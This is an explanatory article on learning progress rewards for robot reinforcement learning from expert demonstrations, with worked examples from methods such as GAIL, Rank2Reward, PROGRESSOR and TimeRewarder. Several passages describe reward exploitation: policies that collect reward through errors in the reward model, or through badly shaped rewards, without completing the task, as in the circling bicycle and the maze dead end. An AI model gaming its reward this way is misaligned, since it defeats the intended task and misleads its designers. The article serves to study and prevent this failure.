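# Progress rewards learned from expert demonstrations, and their errors on states the expert never reached

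## What is a progress reward, and why learn one from demonstrations?

A progress reward is a number used to train a robot or software agent that reflects how much of a task the agent has completed. A model, usually a neural network, estimates this progress from camera images or other readings. Researchers commonly train the model on demonstrations, recordings of an expert completing the task. For a robot arm opening a drawer, the model might output 0.2 when the gripper nears the handle, 0.5 when the drawer starts to move and 1 when it stands open. The arm then gets useful feedback long before it first succeeds.

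Most of the research concerns robot manipulation. In *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) survey the field from early models that learned from demonstrations and the order of video frames to recent systems built on large vision-language models, which take images and text as input. They also find the literature fragmented, with similarly named methods predicting different quantities and their tests measuring different properties.

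### States, actions and return

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. For example, the agent might be a robot arm learning to open a drawer. At each time step, the arm and its surroundings are in some state, which includes the angles of the joints, the position of the gripper and how far the drawer is open. Many systems cannot measure these quantities directly and use a camera image in place of the state. An action is a command to the robot, such as moving the gripper one centimetre to the left. The policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that the agent uses to choose an action in each state. A rollout is one attempt at the task by the policy, from the starting position to success or a time limit.

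After each step the agent receives a reward, r. The return is the sum of the rewards over a rollout, with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after 100 steps adds about 0.37 to the return, and the same reward after 200 steps adds about 0.13, so opening the drawer sooner gives a higher return. Training adjusts the policy to raise its expected return, the average return over possible rollouts. If the designer wants the arm to open the drawer gently but the reward does not depend on force, training does not specifically favour a gentle pull.

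### Why rewards are hard to supply

The simplest reward for the drawer is 1 when it is open and 0 otherwise. This reward is hard to get wrong, but it is sparse. An untrained policy moves the arm almost at random, so it very rarely reaches the handle, grips it and pulls. Nearly every rollout therefore ends with a return of zero, whether the gripper came within a centimetre of the handle or never approached it, and the learning algorithm has no basis for choosing between these rollouts. Zhang and colleagues note that the problem gets worse in long tasks, where the agent makes many decisions before any useful feedback arrives. In *TimeRewarder*, a method for learning progress rewards from video, Liu, Wen and colleagues (2025) assume that a success signal is easy to obtain from a human or a vision-language model, but they still consider it far from enough for efficient training.

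A dense reward gives feedback throughout the task. An engineer could reward the arm for bringing the gripper closer to the handle, for making contact, and for each centimetre the drawer opens. Each term needs a weight, which has to be tuned. If the arm gets a large reward at every step for being near the handle, it may collect more by staying there than by finishing the job. The program must also know where the handle is, and that position is known exactly in a simulator but not in a real kitchen. Zhang and colleagues warn of a similar fault in reward code written by language models, which can be precise and still fail to match the intended task because its variables leave out something important.

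Even a standard hand-written reward can be a poor guide. Liu and colleagues tested their learned reward on ten tasks from Meta-World, a benchmark of simulated table-top manipulation, with 100 expert videos per task. On nine of the ten, policies trained with the learned reward plus a success signal did better than policies trained with the benchmark's own dense reward. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the hand-written rewards often giving little feedback before the gripper touches the object. They were testing their own method, but the result is evidence against assuming that a hand-written reward is the best available.

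### Three uses of demonstrations

Someone who cannot write a good reward for opening a drawer can usually still demonstrate the task, either by hand or by steering a robot arm remotely. There are three main ways to train a policy from recordings of these demonstrations.

Behavioural cloning trains a policy to copy the expert's actions without using a reward. It uses supervised learning, with each recorded state as an input and the expert's action in that state as the correct output. Small mistakes can accumulate when the policy runs. For example, if it stops the gripper one centimetre to the left of where the expert stopped, the recordings contain few examples from that position, so the next action is likely to be a little worse and to move the arm even further from the recorded states. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, attribute this compounding error to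 covariate shift, a mismatch between the states in the training data and the states the policy meets in use. They say behavioural cloning tends to succeed only with large amounts of data.

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from the demonstrations and then trains a policy on it. The aim is to find a reward under which the expert does better than any other policy. In the version that Ho and Ermon take as their starting point, the algorithm looks for the reward function r that maximises

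E_expert[r] − max over π of (E_π[r] + H(π)).

Here E_expert[r] is the expert's expected return and E_π[r] is that of a competing policy π. H(π) is the policy's entropy, a measure of how random its actions are. (Ho and Ermon write the formula with costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed.) Such a reward ranks whole trajectories, so it avoids the compounding error of step-by-step copying. However, many of these algorithms need a lot of computation, because they have to solve a reinforcement learning problem for every candidate reward to find the best competing policy. *Rank2Reward* (Yang, Tjia and colleagues, 2024) also points out that the inferred reward can explain the expert's behaviour well and yet give no guidance to an agent that is still exploring.

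Adversarial imitation learning avoids the repeated inner problem by training the policy and the source of its reward together. The best-known example is Ho and Ermon's method, usually called GAIL. It uses a discriminator, a classifier trained to tell the expert's states and actions from the policy's. *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (2021) describes the procedure as a loop:

1. Run the current policy and store what happens.
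2. Update the discriminator on the stored data and the demonstrations.
3. Update the policy by reinforcement learning, with a reward based on the discriminator's output.

One such reward is −ln(1 − D), where D is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a state and action came from the expert. The reward is about 0.11 when D is 0.1 and about 2.3 when D is 0.9, so the policy receives more reward as its behaviour becomes harder to distinguish from the expert's. But *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) explains that reward becomes harder to obtain as the discriminator keeps improving.

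GAIL trains a policy to match the expert's occupancy measure. A policy's occupancy measure is how often, with discounting, it visits each state and takes each action there. Ho and Ermon show that GAIL's objective minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the policy's occupancy measure and the expert's, with an additional term that favours random policies. This divergence is a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

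How closely a policy resembles the expert is an imperfect measure of how close it is to opening a drawer. Lee, Szot and colleagues (2021), in *Generalizable Imitation Learning from Observation via Inferring Goal Proximity*, argue that a discriminator often relies on features unrelated to the task. For example, if the drawer sits a little further to the right than in any demonstration, the discriminator may identify a rollout as the policy's from the drawer's position alone, and so give a sensible reach for the handle a low reward.

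### Learning from video without actions

Behavioural cloning requires a record of the expert's actions, such as the torque commands sent to a robot's joints. Video supplies only the states, as *Recent Advances in Imitation Learning from Observation* (2019) explains. A recording of a person opening a drawer shows the hand and the drawer but contains no commands to copy.

One workaround is an inverse dynamics model, which estimates the action that leads from one state to the next. The agent can then clone the estimated actions. Liu and colleagues object that a reliable model needs a large amount of data from the robot's own interaction, including data that covers the states the expert visits.

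A reward can score states, or transitions from one state to the next, so learning one does not require the expert's actions. The agent can discover by trial and error which of its own actions lead to high scores. Adversarial imitation needs only a small change for this. The original GAIL discriminator compares state-action pairs, whereas *Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation* (Torabi, Warnell and Stone, 2018) introduced a version that uses only states. The paper reports that this version performs comparably to classical imitation methods that do have the expert's actions.

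Learning a progress reward from videos is practical because many videos of people doing household tasks already exist, whereas recording a robot's actions usually requires someone to operate it remotely or guide its arm by hand. But a human hand looks and moves differently from a gripper, which makes these videos harder to use. Yang and colleagues list this difference among the limitations of their method.

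### Progress from the order of frames

Learning a progress reward is inverse reinforcement learning in the broad sense, because the reward comes from demonstrations. It also assumes that later frames in a successful demonstration are generally closer to completion than earlier ones. For example, a recording of a drawer being opened starts with the drawer shut and ends with it open. In a video of 100 frames, frame 20 can be labeled 0.2 and frame 80 labeled 0.8 without a human annotator. A network can learn to predict these labels, or just to predict which of two frames came later.

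The trained network then serves as the reward model, scoring states or transitions in place of a hand-written reward. At each step, a level reward equals the predicted progress of the current state, while a difference reward equals the change in predicted progress since the previous step. The difference reward is therefore positive when the agent pulls the drawer open and negative when it lets the drawer slide shut. Researchers call a reward well shaped if it guides the agent gradually toward the goal, and both Yang and colleagues and *PROGRESSOR* (2024), another method that learns from expert video, present progress as a way to get such a reward.

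Another reason to predict progress is that it may help a network generalise. Lee and colleagues expect this because placing a state on a continuous scale requires the network to learn more about the task than judging whether an expert produced the state. They tested this in a simulated maze of four rooms, with demonstrations that covered only 25% of the possible starting and goal positions. Their agent succeeded nearly 100% of the time within two million steps, while the other methods that learned without expert actions failed. The order of frames can't fully explain this result, because Lee and colleagues also updated their model during policy training and penalised uncertain predictions.

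There is also some evidence from a real robot arm, which Yang and colleagues trained to open a drawer. GAIL failed to learn the task, but their own method, which combines a progress score with a discriminator similar to GAIL's, produced a successful policy after 6,079 steps. Researchers now train large pretrained models with the same kind of supervision. *Rank-Then-Act* (2026) fine-tunes a vision-language model to rank the frames of expert clips, then trains an agent on the resulting signal with no reward from the environment.

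Progress does not always increase with time. An expert may spend two seconds lining up the gripper while the drawer stays where it is, and the labels rise anyway. Back-and-forth movements cause another problem. Liu and colleagues describe a hand that reaches out to open a drawer and later retracts after placing an object inside. In their example, the two moments look identical on camera, although the first is four steps from the end and the second is only one. A model that takes single frames as input can do no better than predict the average, 2.5 steps.

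### States the expert never reached

These faults affect states that appear in the demonstrations, but a more serious problem arises in states missing from them. In every recording the expert goes to the handle, grips it and pulls, so no frame shows a gripper pressing against the cabinet or closing on empty air beside the handle. An untrained policy, however, starts out almost entirely off the expert's path, and it has to explore to learn.

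An out-of-distribution state is one unlike those in the reward model's training data. The model still scores such a state, but it had no training labels for states like it, so the score may be wrong. According to Liu and colleagues, a model trained only on successes will inevitably encounter such states, and it can score failures too high or successes too low.

A score that is too low can steer the policy away from a good route. Overestimation, a predicted progress or reward that is too high, gives the policy something wrong to pursue. Suppose a gripper closes beside the handle and draws back, and the model assigns 0.7 because the image resembles an expert halfway through the pull. Reinforcement learning will make that movement more frequent if it yields more reward than the alternatives the policy has tried. This is called exploitation, where the policy gains learned reward through the reward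 model's errors without doing the task.

Behavioural cloning also performs poorly in unfamiliar states, but a cloned policy drifts into them by accident. Training on a learned reward pushes a policy toward the unfamiliar states that the reward model scores too highly, so a model can be accurate on nearly all expert footage and still be a bad reward. Yang and colleagues warn that a ranking model trained only on expert states can lead to "arbitrarily incorrect policies". GAIL is partly protected because its discriminator trains on the policy's own rollouts as well as the demonstrations. A progress model trained on demonstrations alone lacks this protection, and Lee and colleagues consider the danger greatest when the demonstrations are few and cover little of the state space.

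## How is a progress model trained from the order of frames?

The order of frames can supply several training labels, and the choice of label affects what the learned reward measures. For example, a recording of a robot arm opening a drawer might have ten frames. The arm is at rest in frame 1, the gripper closes on the handle in frame 4, and the drawer is half open in frame 7 and fully open in frame 10. A network could learn from this recording to predict how many steps remain, which of two frames came later, where a frame lies between a start and a goal, or how much time separates two frames. Each of these predictions is the basis of a published method.

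### Steps remaining

Lee and colleagues train a network f to predict goal proximity, a number that rises to 1 as the remaining steps run out. In a demonstration of T frames, the label for frame t is

δ^(T − t), with δ = 0.95.

Frame 10 has the label 1. Frame 7 has three steps left, so its label is 0.95³, or about 0.857. The labels for frames 4 and 1 are 0.735 and 0.630. Training minimises the average squared difference between prediction and label. For example, a prediction of 0.80 for frame 4 has a squared error of (0.80 − 0.735)², or about 0.004.

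This label depends on the number of steps left, not on the fraction of the task completed. The first frame of a 100-frame demonstration would have a label of 0.006. The label also changes with the expert's speed, although Lee and colleagues write that slow and fast demonstrations lead to the same task progress. If a second expert makes the same movements at half the speed, 12 steps remain instead of 6 when the gripper closes on the handle, and the label falls from 0.735 to 0.540. Lee and colleagues also tried a label that changes linearly with time and one based on ranking, and chose the exponential version because it did better on most tasks.

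The reward is the increase in predicted proximity from one state to the next:

r = f(sₜ₊₁) − f(sₜ).

If the predictions match the labels, the step from frame 4 to frame 5 gives a reward of 0.039 and the last step gives 0.05. The full method also subtracts a penalty for uncertain predictions and keeps training f on the policy's rollouts.

### Which frame came later

Yang and colleagues use only the order of the frames. Their method, Rank2Reward, gives each frame a score u, called its utility, and turns pairs of utilities into probabilities with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons:

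P(frame i is later than frame j) = e^u(i) / (e^u(i) + e^u(j)).

Ten frames make 45 pairs. The loss for each pair is −ln of the probability that the model gives to the correct order. If the utilities are 1 for frame 4 and 3 for frame 7, the model gives the correct order a probability of 0.881, and the loss is 0.127. If the two utilities were swapped, the probability would be 0.119 and the loss 2.127.

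The loss depends only on differences between utilities, so adding 5 to all of them would change nothing. Yang and colleagues therefore set the utility of the starting frame to 0. The probability that a state s is further along than the start is then

p(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−u(s))),

and the reward is ln p(s). With the utilities above, the reward is −0.693 in frame 1, −0.313 in frame 4 and −0.049 in frame 7. It is always negative and moves toward zero as the task advances. The complete method adds a term from a discriminator.

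Yang and colleagues consider it an advantage that a ranking ignores how long the expert took to reach a state. Playing the recording at half speed leaves the order unchanged. But the sizes of the gaps between utilities have no fixed meaning. Doubling the utilities of frames 4 and 7 from 1 and 3 to 2 and 6 keeps their order and lowers the loss from 0.127 to 0.018, but it also changes the reward in frame 4 from −0.313 to −0.127. The size of the reward can therefore depend on details such as when training stops.

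### Position between a start and a goal

*PROGRESSOR* uses three frames from the same video: an initial frame i, a current frame j and a goal frame g. The label is

|j − i| / |g − i|.

If a clip starts at frame 1 and the goal is frame 10, the label for frame 4 is 3/9, or 0.333. If the goal is frame 7 instead, the label is 0.5. Because the goal image is an input, one network can handle several tasks, whereas Rank2Reward needs a separate model for each. Filming the same movement at twice the frame rate leaves the label unchanged.

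The network predicts a normal distribution, with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, instead of a single number. The reason is that camera motion and repeated movements make progress hard to read from real video, and a wide distribution can represent this uncertainty. In training, the target distribution has the label as its mean and max(1/(g − i), ε) as its standard deviation, where ε is a small constant. For frames 1, 4 and 10 the target has a mean of 0.333 and a standard deviation of 0.111, provided that ε is smaller than this. (The paper describes ε as an upper bound on the standard deviation, but in the formula it is a lower bound, which stops the target from becoming extremely narrow in long clips.)

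The loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. For a target with mean m and standard deviation s, it equals

ln(σ/s) + (s² + (m − μ)²) / (2σ²) − ½.

Suppose the network predicts a mean of 0.5 when the target mean is 0.333. The loss is 1.125 with σ = 0.111 and 0.589 with σ = 0.2. But if the predicted mean is correct, the wider prediction raises the loss from 0 to 0.242. Training therefore favours wide distributions only where the network cannot predict the mean well.

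The reward is

r = μ − αH, with α = 0.4,

where H is the entropy of the predicted distribution, ½ ln(2πeσ²). With a mean of 0.333, the reward is 0.645 when σ is 0.111 and 0.410 when σ is 0.2. Two states with the same estimated progress can thus have quite different rewards. The entropy of such a narrow distribution is negative, so the term meant as a penalty on uncertainty adds to the reward in both cases.

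During policy training, the initial and current frames come from the rollout, but the goal frame must come from elsewhere. When Liu and colleagues compared this method with their own, they took goal frames from the expert videos. *PROGRESSOR* keeps training its network during policy training, with a push-back step that lowers the progress predicted for rollout frames.

### Signed distance between two frames

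Liu and colleagues train their model, TimeRewarder, to predict how far apart two frames are in time and in which direction. The label for the pair (u, v) is

(v − u) / (T − 1).

The training target is 0.333 for frames 4 and 7, and −0.333 for the same frames in reverse order. The ten frames make 45 forward and 45 backward pairs. The backward pairs are synthetic negatives, artificial examples of the task going backward, which successful recordings would not otherwise provide.

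The reward will later depend on adjacent frames, so training samples short gaps more often, picking a gap of Δ frames with probability proportional to 1/Δ. In the ten-frame demonstration, about 35% of the sampled pairs are adjacent, compared with 20% if every pair were equally likely.

The network predicts a probability for each of 20 bins that cover the range from −1 to 1. Training converts each label into weights on the two nearest bins, chosen so that the weighted average of the bins equals the label. If each bin stands for its midpoint, one step forward in the ten-frame demonstration, a distance of 0.111, has a weight of 0.61 on the bin at 0.15 and 0.39 on the bin at 0.05. The cross-entropy loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities match these weights. In a 100-frame demonstration, a single step is a distance of only 0.010, so a step forward and a step back use the same two bins,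 at −0.05 and 0.05, with the weights of about 0.4 and 0.6 swapped. In longer recordings, the sign of the reward can therefore depend on a fairly small difference between two predicted probabilities.

To obtain the reward, Liu and colleagues convert the bin probabilities back into a single distance d and add a success signal:

r = d(oₜ, oₜ₊₁) + α × success.

Here oₜ and oₜ₊₁ are consecutive camera images, and success is 1 if the task is complete and 0 otherwise. They set α to ten times the largest progress reward in the first 100 or so rollouts, so that neither part dominates the other. If the predictions are exact, each of the nine steps in the ten-frame demonstration gives a progress reward of 0.111, for a total of 1.

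### Level and difference rewards

Two of these methods reward the agent for where it is (a level reward), and the other two for how far it has just moved (a difference reward). Rank2Reward's reward counts as a level reward because it rises with the predicted progress of the current state. The table compares an arm that holds the drawer half open, as in frame 7, with an arm that moves on to frame 8. It assumes exact predictions, a standard deviation of 0.111 where the reward uses one, and utilities of 3 and 3.5 for the ranking. It leaves out the full methods' success signal, discriminator and uncertainty penalty.

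| Training target | Type of reward | Reward for staying at frame 7 | Reward for moving to frame 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps remaining | difference | 0 | 0.045 |
| Which frame came later | level | −0.049 | −0.030 |
| Position between start and goal | level | 0.978 | 1.089 |
| Signed distance | difference | 0 | 0.111 |

All four rewards favour moving on, but their totals differ over many steps. An arm that waits at frame 7 for 100 steps gets a total of about 98 from the positive level reward and nothing from the difference rewards. If a rollout stops as soon as the drawer is open, a positive level reward can make waiting better than finishing. The negative level reward favours finishing sooner, because every additional step lowers the total.

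Lee and colleagues compared the two types of reward on four tasks, using the same progress model for both and no uncertainty penalty. On average, the difference reward performed 66.7% better than the baseline, a state-only discriminator in the style of GAIL, and the level reward performed 25.8% better. But the level reward did better than the difference reward for a four-legged robot walking to a flag and for a robot hand rotating a block. Lee and colleagues explain that the level reward's bias helps the agent survive longer and reach the goal in these tasks.

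### Potential-based shaping

Difference rewards are closely related to reward shaping, which adds rewards to guide an agent. A badly chosen addition can change which policy is best. Klassen's (2016) lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, on a paper of the same title, give the example of a bicycle that loses 1 for each step and receives 100 at its goal. A designer adds 3 for every step in the right direction. A step forward now gives +2 and a step back gives −1, so the bicycle gains 1 each time it goes forward and back again. It can collect more than 100 without ever reaching the goal. Randløv and Alstrøm saw a similar result in a 1998 experiment. They rewarded an agent for riding a bicycle toward a goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

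Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, showed how to avoid this. The designer assigns a number Φ(s), called a potential, to every state and adds

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the true reward for moving from s to s′, where γ is the discount factor. The bicycle example has no discounting, so γ is 1. With potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 along the route, a step forward still gives +2 but a step back now gives −4. Going forward and back costs 2, exactly as it did before the designer added anything.

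The general result follows from adding up F over a rollout. The potential of each intermediate state appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and the discounting makes the two cancel. This leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state, and a final term γᵀΦ(s_T), which vanishes as the rollout becomes very long. Every policy's return therefore changes by the same amount, so the best policy remains the best. In rollouts that end, the final term can differ between policies unless the potential of every end state counts as zero. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other change to the reward, apart from multiplying it by a positive number or adding a constant, may make a worse policy look best unless the designer knows more about the environment.

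The guarantee applies when F is added to the true reward, but a progress reward often replaces the true reward. Suppose a designer trains an agent on γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) alone. In a rollout without end, every policy has a return of −Φ(s₀), so training has no reason to prefer one policy to another. The difference reward of Lee and colleagues avoids this problem because it leaves out γ. A little algebra shows what remains:

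f(s′) − f(s) = [γf(s′) − f(s)] + (1 − γ)f(s′).

The part in brackets has the potential-based form and does not affect which policy is best. Only the remaining term, (1 − γ)f(s′), does. It is a small level reward, equal to one hundredth of the next state's predicted progress when γ = 0.99. In endless rollouts, a difference reward and a level reward on the next state therefore favour the same policies. They differ when rollouts end, because a level reward stops, whereas the return from a difference reward is the same as if the agent had kept its final progress forever. Under a difference reward, an arm that opens the drawer therefore loses no return by ending the rollout there.

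TimeRewarder is closer to the theorem's setting because it adds its progress reward to a success signal, and Liu and colleagues present it as closely related to potential-based shaping. (They write the formula in terms of the distance to the goal, so the signs are reversed.) But their reward has no γ. It also comes from a network that takes two frames at a time, and nothing forces the network's outputs to be differences of a single potential. For example, the predicted distances from frame 4 to 7 and from frame 7 to 10 need not add up to the predicted distance from frame 4 to 10. The theorem supports the general design of the reward but doesn't guarantee that it leaves the best policy unchanged.

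The theorem also does not cover how quickly the agent learns, which depends on the choice of potential. Klassen explains that an ideal choice is the value V(s), the expected return from state s under the best policy. Shaping changes the value of each state to V(s) − Φ(s), so choosing Φ = V makes it zero everywhere, and the agent can find the best action by looking only one step ahead. In one experiment, an agent crossed a grid with a penalty of 1 per step, and about 80% of its moves went as intended. The potential estimated the value as minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. Ng and colleagues report that potentials of this kind can greatly reduce learning time. A progress model could serve the same purpose if its predictions behave like V.

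### Does value rise along an expert's path?

For progress to behave like V, value must rise from each frame of a demonstration to the next. Liu and colleagues show that it does when every step costs 1 until the agent reaches the goal. On the path of an optimal expert, the value of frame t is

V(sₜ) = −(1 + γ + … + γ^(T − t − 1)).

Without discounting, this value is minus the number of steps left, which is −9 in frame 1, −6 in frame 4, −3 in frame 7 and 0 in frame 10. With a discount factor of 0.95, the value of frame 4 is about −5.30. The goal proximity of Lee and colleagues is the same value on another scale, since 1 + 0.05 × (−5.30) is 0.735, the label they give to frame 4.

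The argument holds only if actions have deterministic outcomes and the expert takes the fastest route, which real experts do not always do. If the gripper misses the handle and backs away for a second attempt, the best achievable value falls while the arm retreats, but all four training methods still treat the later frames as closer to the goal.

Yang and colleagues justify the assumption differently. They assume that the unknown true reward is greater than some positive number ε at every step, and write that this "suggests" that value rises along an optimal path. The Bellman equation, which relates the values of neighbouring states, shows that the conclusion does not follow. Without discounting, and with certain outcomes, the value of a state on the optimal path is the next reward plus the value of the next state:

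V(sₜ) = rₜ + V(sₜ₊₁), and so V(sₜ₊₁) = V(sₜ) − rₜ.

If rₜ is positive, value falls at every step because the agent has less reward left to collect. In the drawer demonstration, a reward of 1 for each of the nine steps gives values that run from 9 down to 0.

Discounting makes a rise possible but does not guarantee it. The equation becomes V(sₜ) = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁), and for positive values the next value is higher only if

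rₜ < (1 − γ)V(sₜ).

For instance, with γ = 0.99 and a current value of 50, the reward for the next step must be below 0.5 for the value to rise. This holds when most of the reward lies ahead. If the arm receives 0.01 per step until the drawer is open and 1 per step while it stays open, the value is about 99 one step before the drawer is open and 100 once it is. If the arm receives the same positive reward at every step forever, the value never changes.

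The mistake has little effect on Rank2Reward because the ranking loss uses only the order of the frames, and a reward of −1 per step is enough to justify treating later frames as better. The same justification would work for PROGRESSOR, which also assumes that value rises toward completion.

### Where time order misleads

If an expert pauses, the same moment can get different labels in two recordings. Suppose a second expert makes the same movements but hesitates for ten frames in front of the handle, so the recording has 20 frames and the gripper closes in frame 14. If the labels measure progress as a fraction of the whole recording, the moment of gripping is now labeled 13/19, or 0.684, compared with 0.333 in the original. A network trained on both recordings with squared error does best by predicting the average for this moment, about 0.51. Counting the remaining steps avoids the conflict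 here, because six steps remain in both recordings. But the hesitation still changes the labels of all the earlier frames, and the first frame's label falls from 0.630 to 0.377.

The images during a pause may also be identical. A ranking model must then give them equal utilities, so it assigns a probability of 0.5 to each order, and training cannot lower the loss for these pairs. TimeRewarder handles this case better because forward and backward pairs of identical images have labels of opposite sign that average to zero, so the pause gives no reward.

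Another way to deal with uneven timing is to divide the task into stages. *SARM* (2025), a reward model for long manipulation tasks, labels the stages of each demonstration and interpolates progress only within a stage. A hesitation before the grip then distorts the labels for the reach but not those for the pull. One part of the network predicts the current stage, and another uses this prediction to estimate progress. However, *Stage-Transition Dense Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that most videos do not come with stage boundaries. Its method finds stages in unlabelled expert videos and rewards both moving between stages and progress within each one.

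Cyclic tasks are harder because the same view comes back at different times. Turning a screw, for example, involves repeatedly gripping, twisting and letting go. Suppose frames 2, 5 and 8 of a ten-frame recording look identical, with relative positions of 0.111, 0.444 and 0.778. With the first and last frames as start and goal, the best normal distribution for *PROGRESSOR* to predict has a mean of 0.444 and a standard deviation of about 0.29. The entropy term reduces the reward to 0.37, compared with 0.76 for an unambiguous frame with the same mean. The agent gets less reward for a state whose position is ambiguous, but the prediction still does not show how many turns are complete.

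Views can also repeat without a cycle. In the drawer example of Liu and colleagues, the hand looks the same when it reaches out and when it retracts. The six frames in the sequence have true distances to the end of 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, but a model of single frames predicts 5, 2.5, 3, 2, 2.5 and 0. A difference reward from these predictions is +2.5, −0.5, +1, −0.5 and +2.5. The total is correct, but two of the expert's five moves receive a negative reward. Using pairs of frames doesn't fully solve the problem, because the repeated view occurs both one step before the third frame and two steps after it.

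Liu and colleagues suggest giving the model a short history of frames so that it can distinguish a hand that is reaching out from one that is retracting. They still list tasks with frequent back-and-forth motion as a limitation of their method. A short history may also miss a relevant event that happened much earlier. For example, a closed drawer looks the same whether or not the robot first put the object inside. *RoboLongR* (2026) similarly argues that high estimated progress on a long task does not prove that the robot completed the earlier steps. Its reward model keeps a memory of the rollout and is trained on the order of the stages, so that the reward can depend on what the robot has already done.

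## What does the model predict for states the expert never reached?

A progress model has no training labels for states outside the demonstrations, so two models can match every demonstration equally well and still give very different scores to a gripper that has closed beside the handle. Which model training produces depends on factors other than the demonstrations, such as the network's design, pretraining and random initial weights.

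### Two models of the same maze

A five-by-five maze shows how far two such models can differ. The start is in the top left corner and the goal is in the bottom right. A wall separates column 4 from column 5 in every row except the top one. The expert walks right along the top row and then down column 5, which takes eight moves. The label after t moves is t/8.

One model could score the cell in column c and row r by how far it lies to the right and down:

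(c + r − 2) / 8.

Another could use d, the smallest number of moves from the cell to the goal:

1 − d/8.

Both formulas reproduce all nine labels on the expert's path exactly, so the training loss doesn't favor either. In the table, cells on the expert's path have a single number because the formulas agree there. The other cells show the right-and-down score first and the score based on actual distance second.

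| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.5 |
| Row 2 | 0.125 / −0.125 | 0.25 / 0 | 0.375 / 0.125 | 0.5 / 0.25 | 0.625 |
| Row 3 | 0.25 / −0.25 | 0.375 / −0.125 | 0.5 / 0 | 0.625 / 0.125 | 0.75 |
| Row 4 | 0.375 / −0.375 | 0.5 / −0.25 | 0.625 / −0.125 | 0.75 / 0 | 0.875 |
| Row 5 | 0.5 / −0.5 | 0.625 / −0.375 | 0.75 / −0.25 | 0.875 / −0.125 | 1 |

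The right-and-down score is too high in all 16 cells that the expert did not visit. It is 0.875 in the dead end next to the goal, at column 4, row 5. But the agent needs nine moves to reach the goal from there, one more than from the start, because it has to go back up, around the wall and down again. An agent that always steps to a neighbouring cell with a higher score, choosing at random when there are two, ends up in this dead end 15 times out of 16.

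More recordings of the same route would not help, because they would not show whether there is a gap in the wall at the bottom. If there were one, the right-and-down score would be exactly correct in every cell, and the expert could still take the same route in the same eight moves.

### What expert behaviour reveals about the reward

Research on inverse reinforcement learning studies a similar question, called identifiability: whether the expert's behaviour determines the reward. It does not, because infinitely many rewards can explain the demonstrations, however many there are (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2025, *Reward Compatibility*). Metelli and colleagues proposed in 2021 that algorithms should look for the set of all such rewards, called the feasible set, instead of picking one. A reward belongs to the feasible set if, under that reward, no policy has a higher expected return than the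 expert's. Even a reward of zero everywhere belongs to it, because all policies then have the same return.

Part of the ambiguity concerns the quantity that a progress model tries to predict. Many theories assume that the expert acts somewhat randomly but chooses better actions more often. In the version that Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) use in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the probability of action a in state s is

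π(a|s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s)) / β).

V(s) is the value of the state, Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a there, and β sets how random the expert is. Without discounting, Q(s, a) is the reward plus the average value of the next state, so

r(s, a) = β ln π(a|s) + V(s) − E[V(s′)].

Demonstrations can reveal π, but every choice of V gives a reward under which the expert behaves the same way. Suppose an expert at the handle pulls with probability 0.9 and β is 1. If V is zero everywhere, the reward for pulling is −0.105. If V is 0.3 before the pull and 0.4 after it, the reward is −0.205, and the expert still pulls with probability 0.9. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) proves that the expert's policy does not constrain the value function at all. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), Magnac and Thesmar had already shown this kind of ambiguity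 in 2002 for dynamic discrete choice models, which economists use to study sequences of decisions.

Expert behaviour alone does not determine V. The choice of V does not change the optimal policy, because V enters the reward as a shaping potential, but a progress model is supposed to learn something like V. The order of frames determines V only if we also assume that the expert takes the fastest route, and then only for states in the recordings.

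Other data can narrow the choice. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* shows that observing agents with different discount rates, or in environments that respond differently to the same actions, can determine the reward up to a constant. Restricting the form of the reward also helps. For rewards that are weighted sums of known features, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that the squared error in the weights shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. However, their measure scales the error in each combination of weights by how strongly that combination affects the loss, so it omits errors in combinations that have no effect on the loss because the expert's behaviour does not reveal them.

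### When the recordings cover only part of the environment

The result that leaves V open assumes that we know the expert's full policy and how the environment responds to every action. Recordings of a skilled expert cover much less. In *Offline Inverse RL*, Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024) study an algorithm that has a fixed set of recordings and cannot explore. They prove that whether a reward belongs to the feasible set depends only on whether the expert's actions are best in the states the expert reaches. The best action in any other state doesn't matter, because an optimal policy never goes there.

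This condition is so weak that the right-and-down score in the maze meets it. Suppose the score is used as a level reward for a fixed number of steps, and the expert stays at the goal after reaching it. No single move raises the score by more than 1/8, so no policy can have a higher score than the expert at any step, and none can have a higher return. The reward is therefore in the feasible set even though it is wrong in 16 of the 25 cells. These errors would never affect a perfectly trained policy, but a policy in training has to pass through such cells before it finds the goal.

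With recordings alone, it can also be impossible to check whether a reward belongs to the feasible set. Suppose that six steps remain and that the expert's route gives a reward of 1 per step, for a total of 6. Moving the gripper left leads to an unrecorded state that gives 2 per step. If a safety stop ends the rollout after one step there, the detour gives only 2 in total and the expert's route is still best. If the arm can stay there until the time limit, the detour gives 12 and is better. The recordings do not show which happens. Lazzati and colleagues prove that no algorithm can learn the feasible set from data with such gaps, even with infinitely many recordings.

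Their later paper replaces the yes-or-no test with a measure of how much more return a policy could earn than the expert under a given reward. In the drawer example, this difference is 0 with the safety stop and 6 without it. The standard version of Lazzati and colleagues' algorithm first explores the environment for information the demonstrations lack, then estimates the difference.

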